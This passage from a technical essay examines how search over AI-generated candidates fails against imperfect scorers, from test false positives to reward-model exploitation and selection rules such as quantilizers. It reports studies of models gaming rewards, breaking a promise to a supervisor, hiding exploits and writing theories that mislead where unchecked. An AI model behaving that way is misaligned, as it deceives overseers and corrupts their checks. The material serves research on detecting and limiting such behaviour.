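N doesn't appear in the formula. More attempts raise the chance that some program will pass, but not the chance that a passing program is correct. Iyengar gives the exact chance of success after N attempts as this ceiling multiplied by 1 − (1 − s)^N, where s = pt + (1 − p)f is the chance that a single attempt passes.

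The table shows the results for tests that pass 90 percent of correct programs and 5 percent of wrong ones.

| Chance that one attempt is correct | Coverage at N = 100 | Chance of submitting a correct program at N = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 94.7% |
| 10% | 100% | 66.7% |
| 1% | 63% | 15.3% |
| 0.1% | 9.5% | 1.8% |

Even an unlimited search would raise the figures in the last column by less than 0.1 percentage points. Passing the tests is nearly conclusive evidence of a correct program on an easy problem, but almost worthless on a very hard one, where wrong programs vastly outnumber right ones. Hard problems are also the main reason to run a long search. Accuracy levels off here because a wrong program that passes the tests only ties with the correct programs. In the earlier case, it collapsed because rare spurious candidates outscored every sound one.

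Stroebl and colleagues measured the effect on HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks. They selected programs using the original tests, then judged their correctness with a much larger set. In one task, a program had to return the positive numbers in a list. One candidate wrongly turned fractions into whole numbers but passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers. Weaker models wrote more of these false positives. Even with unlimited attempts, some of them would not have matched the accuracy of a single attempt by GPT-4o, a stronger model.

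Although the ceiling for each problem is fixed, the share of wrong programs among those submitted rises with the number of attempts. Easy problems get a passing program within the first few tries, so the programs that pass later come mostly from hard problems, where a passing program is more likely to be wrong. If a wrong program does four times as much harm as a correct one does good, submitting a program is worthwhile only if it has at least an 80 percent chance of being correct. At that ratio, Stroebl and colleagues found that the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models they compared, even if computing power was free. Current models would have higher ceilings on such simple tasks, but the same arithmetic applies to tasks that are hard for them.

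*Mining or Synthesis?* (Rao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in mathematics when human experts re-examined solutions that had passed an automatic check. When the generator needed two attempts to get a pass, 28 percent of the passing solutions were wrong. This rose to 35 percent for three or four attempts and 49 percent for five to eight. One AI judge found only about half as many of these errors as the experts did, and another found about a quarter.

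Tests also reject correct programs. Brown and colleagues found that 35 of 122 programming-contest problems had tests that rejected solutions known to be correct. In a collection of real software repairs, 11.3 percent of the problems had tests that gave inconsistent results for the same program. Wrongly rejecting a program usually only wastes time, because the generator can write another, but the search ends when the tests accept an incorrect one.

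A stronger check can look for evidence against a program instead of running a fixed set of tests. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which one language model lists the task's requirements without seeing the candidate. Other models propose checks, run them and review the evidence, and fixed code turns the results into a verdict. On 36 tasks with both successful and failed attempts, the system chose a successful attempt for 30, while the rating method of Kwok and colleagues did so for 24 using the same underlying model.

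The scoring rule may overstate the new system's performance, because it counts a tie for first place as a success if any of the tied attempts succeeded. The checks also made an agent take roughly ten times as long when it used them during its work.

In one case, Sun and colleagues' system found a fault that the benchmark's official tests had missed. The task was to compute a matrix's dominant eigenvalue and eigenvector faster than a standard routine. One agent's program used a shortcut that fails when the entries of the matrix differ enormously in size. The program got full marks on the official tests, which reset the random number generator each time and so checked correctness on only one matrix of each size. A separate speed test used 100 more matrices per size but did not check the answers. The system tried 4,083 matrices and found one on which the program was wrong.

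### Scores computed by code

Many mathematical searches have a scorer that directly calculates how good a candidate is. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, uses language models to write and revise programs that produce mathematical objects, such as arrangements of points, and fixed code scores each object. In *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, Tao and Wagner (2025) tried it on 67 problems. AlphaEvolve matched the best known result on most and improved on it in several.

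It also found loopholes in the scoring code. If a condition has to hold everywhere but the code tests it only on a grid of points, the search can find an object that meets the condition at those points and violates it between them. Rounding errors and numerical tolerances create similar loopholes. This scoring uses no neural network, so exploitation is not unique to learned scorers.

The scoring code can often be fixed, however. The mathematicians can use exact arithmetic, or interval arithmetic, which replaces each rounded number with guaranteed upper and lower bounds. If some uncertainty remains, they can give a candidate the worst score consistent with it. They can make the code more accurate and search as hard as before because they know exactly what the score should measure, whereas nobody can define a promising research idea that precisely.

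### Proof checkers

A proof checker such as Lean leaves the search almost nothing to exploit. A person or AI system writes a statement and its proof in a formal language, and a small program checks that every step follows by the rules of logic. Unless the checker has a bug, f is zero, so the ceiling in the formula above is 100 percent for any problem the generator has some chance of solving. An accepted proof found after a million failures is as trustworthy as one found on the first try, and any increase in coverage means more problems solved.

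In November 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which said roughly that a short path along the edges connects any two corners of a high-dimensional polyhedron. *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved!* (Huiberts, 2026) and *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False* (Kalai, 2026) report that the proof passed Lean. A mathematician can determine whether the conjecture is false without knowing how many attempts came before this one or why the generator tried it.

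The same argument is much harder to check when it is written in ordinary language. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, planted subtle errors in solutions to problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad and had experts and 20 language models grade them from 0 to 7. Agreement between two experts was 0.76, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, and no model agreed with the experts that closely. The experts gave the same grade only 58 percent of the time. A search over proofs written in prose would therefore face the same problems as a search over answers, even though each proof is either valid or not.

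Lean can't check whether the formal statement means what people think it means. A system that wrote its own statements could prove something easier than the original question without anyone noticing. This risk is manageable for a famous conjecture, because the statement is usually far shorter than the proof and experts can settle it before the search begins.

### Why most theories lack an exact checker

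Long searches are dependable when wrong candidates can't pass the check, or when researchers can cut the rate of wrong acceptances faster than they increase N. The first condition fails for most empirical theories. A theory makes claims about cases that nobody has observed, so observations can't settle it the way Lean settles a theorem. Several theories may also agree on all the existing data. Writing a theory as a program lets researchers compute its likelihood exactly, but the likelihood only measures how well the theory fits those data.

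New experiments can partly replace a checker. Suppose that a wrong theory has a 5 percent chance of passing each experiment, independently of the others. Of 1,000 wrong theories, about 50 would pass one experiment and two or three would pass two. The chance that any would pass three is about 12 percent. With a million wrong theories, two or three more experiments would probably rule out all of them. The number of experiments needed grows only with the logarithm of N.

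The independence is a strong assumption. A theory that is wrong only at untested temperatures will pass every experiment at ordinary temperatures, however many times it is tested there. Researchers have to choose experiments that could expose different kinds of error, which is difficult if they don't know what the errors are.

The other obstacle is the time and money needed to test every candidate in the first round. Where real tests are slow and expensive, as in biomedicine, a learned scorer would have to choose the few theories that researchers test. If it overrates those theories, the experiments may correctly reject all of them while a better, lower-ranked theory remains untested.

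## Generators that learn what the scorer overrates

In best-of-N search, finding a fault in the scorer once doesn't make it easier to find again. If one candidate in 1,000 is spurious and outscores all the sound ones, a search of ten has about a 1 percent chance of returning one, and so does the next search. Once the ratings influence what the generator proposes, finding a fault does make it easier to find again.

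### Revising the current winner

Suppose a scorer overrates theories that contain three particular stock phrases, and a random candidate has a 1 percent chance of containing each one. An independent search needs about a million candidates to find one with all three. Suppose instead that each phrase raises the rating by itself, and that the system keeps revising its current winner, accepting any revision with a higher rating. If a revision has a 1 percent chance of adding any given phrase, the system collects all three after about 180 revisions on average. It has then moved at least 13.8 nats from the generator's own distribution, whereas best-of-180 moves 4.2. If the rating rose only when all three phrases were present, revision would lose this advantage, because the system couldn't use the rating to collect them one at a time.

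Ordinary errors build up in the same way. In the normal-error model with equal variances, suppose the search starts from an average candidate, and each revision changes the true score and the error by independent normal amounts with a standard deviation of 0.3. The system makes 100 revisions per round and keeps the top-rated one. Revisions inherit their parent's true score and error, and each round adds about 0.53 to both. After ten rounds, or 1,000 ratings, the candidate has a true score of 5.3 and the scorer overstates it by 5.3. Best-of-1,000 would have given a true score and an error of 2.29 each.

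So revision can find much better theories, as long as real improvements remain. Once the theory is as good as the generator can make it, revisions differ only in their scoring errors. In this example, each further round then adds 0.75 to the overstatement without improving the theory.

A generator can learn what the scorer overrates only if the scorer repeats its mistakes, as a fixed network does. If the ratings come from a small random set of test questions, drawing new questions each round prevents candidates from inheriting a parent's chance advantage on the old ones.

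### Training on the winners

A developer can also train the generator on its own selected outputs. Suppose this works perfectly, so that a single draw from the new generator is distributed like the winner of best-of-10 from the old one. The best of ten new draws is then distributed like the best of 100 old ones. Four rounds are equivalent to best-of-10,000, where nearly every winner is spurious, with only 40 ratings per question. After training on the fourth round's winners, even a single draw with no selection is almost certain to be spurious. An auditor who read only the selection code would see N = 10 in every round.

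Real training copies the winners imperfectly, and it can only teach the generator scorer faults that appear in the sample. With 50 training questions and ten candidates for each, the first round has a 61 percent chance of containing no spurious candidates. With 5,000 questions, it would contain about 50 spurious candidates, nearly all of them winners. The generator may learn what these have in common and apply it to questions outside the training set, whereas best-of-N has to sample a new spurious candidate for each question.

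### Reinforcement learning against the scorer

Best-of-N uses only the ranking, so a candidate overrated by one point and a candidate overrated by 100 are equally certain to win if both come first. Reinforcement learning also responds to the size of the score. With a penalty of strength β for diverging from the original generator, the ideal end point of training gives each output a probability proportional to

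(original probability) × exp(score / β).

Suppose the scorer gives one spurious output a score of 1 and everything else a score of 0, and the original generator produces that output once in a million tries. The trained generator produces it 2 percent of the time with β = 0.1 and 99.8 percent of the time with β = 0.05.

Actual training runs may stop well short of this end point. *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* (2026) describes 18 runs of 400 steps, half of them with a reward model altered to score formatting higher. For a modest change in reward, the formula implies that halving β should double the response. In the experiments, the fitted final response rose by only about 38 percent, and how fast formatting increased early on hardly depended on β. The paper's conjecture is that the training process contains a hidden penalty of its own. In a test with matching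 increases and decreases in the reward, this extra penalty appeared after the increase but not after the decrease, so the conjecture is at best part of the explanation.

A generator can also pick up traits that the scorer doesn't reward. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies the Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection. The equation's simplest form sets the change in a trait's average level after one update equal to the covariance, across outputs, between the trait and how strongly the update favours each output. In a small simulated example where the reward depended only on the quality of an action, a trait spread if it tended to accompany good actions and declined if it tended to accompany bad ones. If no output shows a trait, the covariance is zero and selection cannot make the trait more common, so reinforcement learning can reinforce a fault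 only after some output has shown it.

Generators readily find a scorer's faults when those faults are common. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* tested language models in four games with built-in loopholes, including one that let the model tamper with its reward and one that let it evaluate itself. The models often learned to exploit the loopholes without being told to. A single model can also learn to exploit many faults. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) released a language model that exploits known biases of reward models and hides that it does so. They trained it this way deliberately, to give auditors practice, so it is evidence that such a generator can exist but not that one would arise by accident.

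### Working out what the scorer wants

Instead of learning each scorer's faults separately, a generator trained against many scorers might learn to work out what the current one rewards and produce that. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), at Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested for this habit, which they call reward-seeking, in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. They define it by how much a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader (their word for the scorer) rewards. High scores alone can't reveal it, because a model that aims to help the user and one that aims to please the grader behave identically whenever the grader rewards helping the user.

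They therefore changed the beliefs. They took two copies of a model and trained each on about 9,000 invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards list comprehensions, a compact way of building lists in the programming language Python, while users prefer ordinary loops. The other copy's documents reverse the two preferences. Both copies then wrote code, and the researchers measured

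gap = (rate of comprehensions when the grader likes them and users don't) − (rate when users like them and the grader doesn't).

A positive gap means the model favors the grader. The documents never describe how AI models behave, so the model can't produce the gap by imitation. The opposition between the two parties matters because models tend to assume they agree. In preliminary experiments with documents about only one party, models trained to please different parties all shifted by roughly the same amount, whichever party the documents described.

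The researchers checked the method on three versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b. They had trained one to please users, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, each version favoured the party it had been trained to please. Another version, which Redwood Research had independently trained to cheat on tests, had an average gap of 86 percentage points in favour of the grader, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

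They then measured checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 without safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, the average gap in favour of the grader trended upward during training, while gaps between pairs of other parties changed comparatively little. In one test of honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then found that it couldn't finish the task without it. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

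| Checkpoint | Documents: grader rewards finishing the task | Documents: grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The 87 percent is close to the late checkpoint's rate before it read any documents. So learning that the grader rewards finishing the task changed little, and most of the gap came from the copy that learned the grader rewards honesty. That copy behaved well, but apparently because it expected honesty to score well.

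The result comes from intermediate checkpoints of one training run, not the o3 that OpenAI released. The longer paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), restricts its claims to the kinds of task tested and can't rule out that some unnoticed feature of the documents favoured one party. Later checkpoints may also be better at acting on what they have read, although that alone would probably have widened the gaps between the other parties too. During a training course, vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried the method on checkpoints of the open model Olmo 3 from before and after reinforcement learning and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 may have had too little reinforcement learning for the effect to appear, but one failed replication can't establish that.

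Variety in training may also explain such differences. Suppose a developer can run 10,000 training updates. If they all come from one environment, a trick that works only there and a general habit of working out what the grader rewards can each be reinforced up to 10,000 times. If the updates are spread evenly over 100 environments, each local trick can be reinforced at most 100 times, while the general habit can still be reinforced up to 10,000 times. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, presents a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that more varied training with the same computing power favours strategies that work across environments, such as reward-seeking.

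*Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a toy model. In the toy model, reward-seeking that starts out rare can still come to dominate if training is varied enough, and the rarer it is, the more variety it needs. Discussion of that post adds that what a model learns in one environment has to carry over to the others. It also points out that arithmetic carries over but isn't reward-seeking, so variety should favour good general skills as well. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several motivations close to reward-seeking are at least comparably plausible.

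The o3 experiment matters for a search over theories because the models changed their behaviour after reading about the grader, without being rewarded for it. A generator like this might exploit a fault in the scorer on its first attempt if it had read about the fault in a paper. The number of candidates would then be a poor measure of how hard the system had optimised against the scorer.

### Searching for the most convincing explanation

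When theories are written in ordinary language, the scorer may be a person or a network trained to imitate one. Paul Christiano proposed a search of this kind in 2020, called "learning the prior", which Beth Barnes explains in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)* (2021). The method is meant to address neural networks' bad priors. Christiano argues in *Better priors as a safety problem* that, because of these priors, networks need more data and generalize in ways people wouldn't endorse.

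Suppose that every husky in a set of labelled photographs is standing on snow, and that the new photographs also show huskies on grass. A network may learn that a husky is whatever appears above a white background. A person would find that rule absurd and prefer "a husky is a large, fluffy, wolf-like dog", even without knowing what huskies look like. Imitative generalization uses the person's prior by searching for the text z that maximizes

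log Prior(z) + Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, z).

Here xᵢ is a labelled photograph and yᵢ is its label. The prior is how plausible a person finds the text, and P is the probability the person gives to the correct label after reading it. Networks learn to imitate both judgments, so the search can query them as often as it needs. People then use the text the search selects to label some new photographs, and another network learns from those labels to label the rest. Barnes expects the final answers to be correct if the networks can learn the human judgments and have plenty of representative samples. The example is deliberately easy, since people could study the breeds themselves. The scheme is meant for questions people can't answer unaided, where z might be a very long body of scientific claims.

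Both terms come from learned scorers, so a hard search will find texts that the networks overrate. Perfect imitation wouldn't remove the problem, because a text can also mislead the person.

The prior is easier to inflate than the likelihood. Persuasive writing can't raise a text's likelihood unless it helps the reader predict the labels better, but the prior is only the reader's opinion. Suppose there are 1,000 photographs, half of huskies and half of malamutes. A good rule lets the reader identify 90 percent of them with 90 percent confidence, which gives a log likelihood of −325 nats. If the rule's log prior is −50, its total is −375. A rival text simply lists the 1,000 labels. Its log likelihood is 0, but the list needs 1,000 bits, so an accurate log prior would be −693 nats and the list would score lower than the rule. If the list came with an argument that made the reader overrate its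 prior by more than 318 nats, it would score higher than the rule, despite being useless for new photographs.

That is an enormous error, but to notice it the reader would have to tell a probability of about 10⁻³⁰¹ from one of about 10⁻¹⁶³, and nobody has reliable intuitions about such numbers. It is hard to assign a prior even to one simple claim. A long text makes many claims that interact, so the reader can't just rate each one and multiply. If confident or flattering wording raises the rated prior, the search will favour that wording without any intention to deceive.

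Critics and defenders of the scheme have discussed several remedies:

- The reader could judge only whether a particular change makes the text more or less plausible. This avoids the huge numbers, although small biases could still add up over many changes.
- The system could ask people for new judgments as the search moves, since the imitating networks only have to be accurate near the current text. This would correct errors of imitation but not human errors.
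- AI assistants could help the reader find flaws. In debate, a related proposal, two AI systems argue opposite sides in front of a human judge. Barnes told Filan (2021) how imitative generalization could strengthen debate, and debate might in turn expose a text that is persuasive but wrong.

The scheme also has an advantage over asking a predictor to explain its answer, because the explanation may have nothing to do with how the predictor reached that answer. In this scheme, people make the predictions from the text, so the text has to contain the knowledge. Testing the text on more labelled photographs would immediately expose the list of labels. Neither safeguard catches a false claim about cases that no labelled example tests, such as what huskies look like in summer. *Notes on Learning the Prior* connects the wider difficulty to goals that people can't check accurately, which are also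 the goals they would most want such a scheme for.

### Agents inside hypotheses

A more exotic worry is that a theory could predict well because it contains an agent that wants people to trust the theory. Christiano made the argument in a 2016 post about the Solomonoff prior, and Mark Xu explained it at greater length in "The Solomonoff Prior Is Malign" (2020). The Solomonoff prior gives weight to every program that outputs a sequence of data, halving the weight for each extra bit of length.

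Some short programs specify simple laws of physics and run them for a very long time. Intelligent life may evolve in some of these simulated universes. Beings there could realize that someone elsewhere is using the Solomonoff prior to make decisions, and that one of the theories in that prior is a program that runs their universe and reads off the symbols at some easily described place. They could then write accurate predictions at that place until an important decision depends on the next one, and then write whatever serves their interests.

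Whether this would work depends on the program's length. An honest theory of a camera's recordings has to specify our laws of physics and then where in the universe the camera is. The simulated agents could work out which recordings are likely to influence important decisions, so their program may need fewer bits to locate the camera. Suppose the honest program has 1,000 bits and the agents' program has 980. The agents' theory then starts out about a million times as probable, and data that both theories predict equally well never change that ratio. If the agents' program has 1,020 bits, their theory is about a millionth as probable as the honest one and hardly affects any prediction. Nobody knows the real lengths. One confident false prediction would destroy the posterior of the agents' theory and end their influence, so they would have a reason to wait for a decision that matters before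 making one.

One objection is that the agents would have to work out, from inside another universe, who is using the prior and for what. Another is that the best response to the argument may remove the agents' motive. Xu considers the possibility that everyone who understands the danger stops using the prior, which would leave nothing worth influencing, though this fails if some users never notice the danger. People could also reduce the agents' advantage by building into their own prior the reasoning that helps the agents find important recordings.

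In practice, the most important assumption is unlimited computing power. The Solomonoff prior doesn't penalize running time. Adding a one-bit penalty for every doubling of the time would make little difference, since even 10⁵⁰ steps would add only 166 bits. But a real computer has a hard limit, which rules out simulating a civilization from the laws of physics. It also rules out the intended program, which simulates our whole universe. A practical search therefore has to use approximate theories, to which the comparison of program lengths no longer applies.

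The argument also requires a class of hypotheses large enough to contain agents. A formula for the speed of a chemical reaction can't contain one. A hypothesis that includes a large neural network might, without having to simulate evolution first. A theory in ordinary language does nothing until someone reads it, so an agent could act through it only by influencing the reader, which is the problem of persuasion again.

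Even if such hypotheses exist and would get top ratings, a search has to find them. If the generator produces one with probability q, the chance that N independent draws include any is at most N × q. Typing random bits produces a given 980-bit program with probability about 10⁻²⁹⁵, so 10²⁴ attempts would find it with probability around 10⁻²⁷¹. The Solomonoff prior has no such protection, because it sums over every program at once. But random typing would almost certainly miss the honest program too, so a useful generator concentrates on plausible theories, and the risk depends on how often it produces a hypothesis with an agent in it. For a language model trained on human writing, which includes stories about deceptive agents and discussions of this very argument, q could be far higher than random typing suggests, though few of these hypotheses would also predict the data well.

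Revision and training can reach hypotheses that independent draws never would, but only through a series of intermediate hypotheses with improving ratings. Half of a simulated civilization predicts nothing, so there is probably no such series leading to the agents in Christiano's argument. There may be one leading to agents inside neural networks, since the Sokoban networks learned planning through many small updates.

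An agent is more likely to appear in the generator itself. Højmark and colleagues' definition of reward-seeking includes models that please the grader to protect some other goal, such as avoiding modification or gaining influence later. A generator like that could deliberately write theories that are accurate wherever anyone will check them and misleading elsewhere. This would require neither simulated universes nor a long search, and the Scientist AI design allows its Explainer to be such a generator.

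## Selection rules that allow for the scorer's errors

Best-of-N returns the top-rated candidate, however implausible its rating. Other selection rules use the same candidates and ratings but rely less on the ratings. A good test case for them is the earlier example with normal errors and one spurious candidate in 1,000, where the best-of-N winner gets worse once N passes about 140.

### Softening the choice

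*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) introduces a rule that picks at random but favours high ratings:

1. Draw N candidates independently and rate them.
2. Give each candidate a weight of exp(score / T), where T is a setting called the temperature.
3. Return one candidate at random, with probability proportional to its weight.

A temperature T near zero gives ordinary best-of-N, and a very high one gives a random draw. Suppose ratings run from 0 to 1 and T is 0.2. If 999 sound candidates are rated 0.5 and one spurious candidate is rated 1, the spurious one gets 12 times the weight of any other. The rule returns it 1.2 percent of the time, while best-of-N always does. With 10,000 candidates, ten of them spurious, and the same ratings, the chance of returning a spurious one is still 1.2 percent.

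As N grows, the output distribution approaches the ideal end point of reinforcement learning described earlier, with T in place of the penalty strength β. For scores between 0 and 1, the remaining KL divergence is at most sinh²(1/(2T))/N. With T = 0.2 and N = 1,000, this bound is 0.04 nats. With T = 0.05, it guarantees a divergence below one nat only when there are more than 100 million candidates.

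Limiting the range of the scores provides most of the protection against the scorer's errors. If scores have no upper limit and a spurious candidate scores 10 points above the rest, at T = 1 it gets 22,000 times the weight of any other, so sampling by weight instead of taking the top candidate hardly helps. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, avoid this by replacing each score with its rank on a scale from 0 to 1. At T = 0.01, the top thousandth of candidates gets 9.5 percent of the probability. Best-of-100 gives them the same share, but with ranks and a fixed T, the share does not grow with N.

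HedgeTune, Khalaf and colleagues' method for choosing the temperature, needs both proxy scores and true scores for a sample of candidates. It converts the proxy scores to ranks, estimates how the expected true score changes with the temperature, and solves for the point where the change is zero. For soft best-of-N, this is the point where rank and true score have zero covariance among the outputs the rule returns. The designer stops sharpening the choice there because a higher proxy score no longer goes with a better candidate. The same method can choose N for ordinary best-of-N and tune Best-of-Poisson, a variant that draws N at random from a Poisson distribution. Best-of-Poisson stays within 0.007 nats of the ideal trade-off between proxy score and divergence.

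HedgeTune relies on a theorem that the expected true score has at most one turning point as selection gets stronger, but the theorem is too strong as stated. Suppose candidates have a true score of 1 if the scorer rates them between the 50th and 90th percentiles or above the 99.9th, and 0 otherwise. The winner's expected true score under best-of-N is 0.61 at N = 3, 0.05 at N = 45 and 0.63 at N = 1,000, so it has two turning points. Real scorers may seldom produce this pattern, but plotting the whole curve is safer than solving for one point on it.

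Khalaf and colleagues first tested the method on 60,000 responses to a single prompt. They treated the ratings as correct except among the top-rated responses, where they made the true score fall as the rating rose. When this affected only the top 5 percent, tuned soft best-of-N had a 10 percent higher true score than best-of-N from about 50 candidates onwards. They then trained small scorers on comparisons labelled by a gold reward model, and in some runs they flipped a quarter of the labels. Tuned soft best-of-N reached the peak true score and stayed there as N increased. When a scorer disagreed with the gold model throughout, the best setting ignored the scorer and returned a random candidate.

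Selection adds almost no computation, but tuning requires true scores. Khalaf and colleagues suggest using a more powerful judge, too expensive for everyday use, to stand in for those scores. The judge's mistakes then affect the tuned setting.

### Picking at random from the top

Jessica Taylor's quantilizer picks at random from the top fraction q of the generator's output. Its main guarantee, according to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's summary of Taylor's work, *New paper* (2015), is that picking from the top 10 percent has at most 10 times the expected cost of sampling directly from the generator, and picking from the top 1 percent has at most 100 times.

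Discarding everything outside the top fraction q multiplies the probability of each remaining candidate by 1/q. Any harm that depends on the candidate can therefore become at most 1/q times as large on average, even if the designer doesn't know what the harm is or which candidates cause it. No other rule with the same guarantee achieves a higher expected proxy score.

Best-of-N has a similar guarantee, because it makes no candidate more than N times as likely, but the guarantee weakens with every extra candidate. A quantilizer is more practical in a search over candidates, where the generator supplies the distribution it needs. LessWrong's *Quantilization* describes it as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design, which is fair for an agent whose designers would first need a distribution of human-like actions. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*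 (Sriraman and Block, 2026) gives a version that takes about one more line of code than best-of-N. It draws N candidates, keeps the top N/M and returns one of them at random. M controls how hard the system selects, and N only controls how accurately the sample represents the generator's output.

The table applies this rule to the test case, with M = 100.

| N | True score, best-of-N | True score, random pick from the top 1% |
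|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.60 | 1.60 |
| 1,000 | 0.84 | 1.70 |
| 10,000 | 0.00 | 1.72 |

About one-tenth of the top 1 percent is spurious at any N, so the true score stays near 1.7, slightly better than best-of-N at its peak. If the rule picked from the top 0.1 percent instead, spurious candidates would fill nearly the whole group at large N, and the true score would fall towards zero. The designer therefore needs a rough idea of how common gross errors are in order to choose the cutoff.

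Sriraman and Block measure success by the win rate, which is how often the chosen answer is better than a fresh draw from the generator. In their analysis, ε is the share of random pairs on which the scorer and the true score disagree. Ignoring constant factors, their rule's win rate falls short of a comparison selector's by at most Mε + 1/N, plus a term for any win rate that selector gains only by raising some candidates' probabilities more than M times. For best-of-N, the first term grows with N instead of M. They also prove that, up to a logarithmic factor, no rule has a better win-rate guarantee than best-of-N with a well-chosen N.

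This guarantee may be of little use for real scorers. A win rate can't exceed 1, so the bound holds trivially once Mε reaches 1. A scorer that gets 20 percent of pairs wrong, which is typical of the reward models described earlier, reaches that point at M = 5. Much stronger selection can still work, as it does in the table, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it. The win rate also doesn't measure how bad a loss is, so returning a disastrous theory once in a hundred searches lowers it by at most one percentage point.

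*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) examines when quantilizers are the right choice. The true score is the proxy score plus a hidden part, which is negative for overrated candidates and positive for underrated ones. If underrating has a limit but overrating can be arbitrarily severe, quantilizing gives the best guarantee. If overrating has a limit but underrating doesn't, either picking the top-rated candidate or copying the base distribution gives a better guarantee. A scorer of theories might be wrong in both directions. Bengio and colleagues expect theirs to underrate computationally demanding theories, and nobody has set a limit on how far it might overrate others. If neither error has a limit, only copying the base distribution gives any guarantee.

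Carey also trained quantilizers on human play in three computer games with flawed scoring. In all three games, the quantilizers beat agents that maximized the flawed score, but they substantially outperformed plain imitation only in a game about a hopping robot. They did somewhat worse than imitation in a pinball game, the only one of the three where the theory provides a guarantee. The quantilizers had to learn a whole policy from a few hundred or a few thousand recordings, so imperfect imitation may explain some of these results.

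A quantilizer also depends on the quality of what it samples from. If the generator produces a spurious candidate once in ten draws instead of once in 1,000, the top 1 percent can be entirely spurious. The bound still holds, but it rules nothing out, because 100 times a 10 percent risk is more than 100 percent. Repeated selection also weakens the bound. If the generator learns from the top 10 percent of its own output for four rounds, the bound allows the risk to grow by a factor of 10,000.

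### Pessimism by limiting the weights

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, ask how close any selection rule can come to an ideal selector if the rule sees only ratings and the generator's probabilities. Their answer depends on the scorer's root-mean-square error on the generator's ordinary output, ε, and on the coverage, C. C is the average, over the ideal selector's outputs, of each output's probability under that selector divided by its probability under the generator. If one draw in 50 is right, and the ideal selector returns only right answers in their original proportions, every ratio is 50, so C is 50.

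Huang and colleagues prove that every selection rule has cases where it falls short of the ideal by at least a quarter of √C × ε, where C is the coverage and ε is the scorer's typical error. With a coverage of 50 and a typical error of 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, the shortfall in those cases is at least 0.035. A better selection rule can't remove it, but a better scorer or generator could.

Best-of-N can fall much further short. It makes each candidate at most N times as likely, so the mean squared error among its winners is at most Nε², and the typical error is at most √N × ε. With ε = 0.02, this limit is 0.2 at N = 100 and reaches 1, the whole scale, at N = 2,500. Huang and colleagues construct cases where the loss grows at about this rate. A small N keeps the error down but may miss the good candidates, and N is the only setting to adjust. With moderate coverage, even the best N can leave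 a loss of around ε^(2/3), while the best possible rule loses around ε. Ignoring constants, these losses are 0.01 and 0.001 when ε = 0.001.

Their own algorithm separates the two jobs:

1. Draw N candidates and rate them.
2. Choose a caution setting β and find the threshold λ at which the average of max(0, (score − λ)/β) over the candidates equals 1.
3. Go through a set of candidates one at a time. Accept each with probability proportional to max(0, (score − λ)/β), and return the first one accepted. If none passes, return one more random draw.

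For example, if four candidates are rated 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9 and β = 0.1, the threshold is 0.55, and the rule picks the top candidate about 88 percent of the time and the second about 12 percent. With β = 0.3, the threshold falls to 0.23, and the top three candidates get 56, 31 and 14 percent. Above the threshold, a candidate's weight rises linearly with its score, whereas in soft best-of-N it rises exponentially, so an extreme rating adds much less probability under this rule. Linear weights can also require fewer candidates. The number needed grows with the score range divided by β, while imitating exponential weights by the same accept-or-reject method can take a number exponential in that ratio.

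With β set to ε/√C, the loss matches the theoretical minimum up to a constant factor once N is on the order of 1/ε, and the guarantee holds for every larger N. Best-of-N needs somewhat fewer candidates for its weaker guarantee. The designer has to estimate both ε and C, and C depends on an ideal selector that is unavailable.

The experiments are less impressive than the theorems. Huang and colleagues used Phi-3-Mini as the generator and compared the rule with best-of-8,192 on three sets of questions and four reward models. The new rule did better in eight of the 12 comparisons, although they had tuned β and not N. The margins of error overlapped in all but one comparison, in which best-of-N lowered accuracy on grade-school mathematics by 5.6 percent relative to a random answer and the new rule raised it by 0.9 percent. Huang and colleagues point out that all the answers were either right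 or wrong, and that their theory predicts well-tuned best-of-N is already close to optimal in that case.

Sriraman and Block dispute the use of average true score as the measure. Doubling every score doesn't change which candidate best-of-N picks, but it does change the squared error, and many reward models learn only from comparisons, so their scores have no natural scale. They show that Huang and colleagues' rule can have an arbitrarily worse win rate than a random pick from the top-scoring candidates. For theories, though, the size of the score often does matter, because an estimated log posterior has a definite scale and a slightly wrong theory is far more useful than a badly wrong one. Average true score therefore seems the better measure when the scores are probabilities.

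### Penalizing unfamiliar candidates

Although researchers call the previous rule pessimistic, it never asks whether a particular rating is reliable. Two candidates with the same score get the same weight, even if one resembles the scorer's training data and the other is gibberish. *From Curiosity to Caution* describes a penalty that distinguishes between them:

1. Take a middle layer of the reward model and record its internal activity on ordinary answers from the generator.
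2. Train a small second network to predict this activity from the answers.
3. For each new candidate, measure the squared error of the prediction. A large error suggests that the candidate is unlike the ordinary answers.
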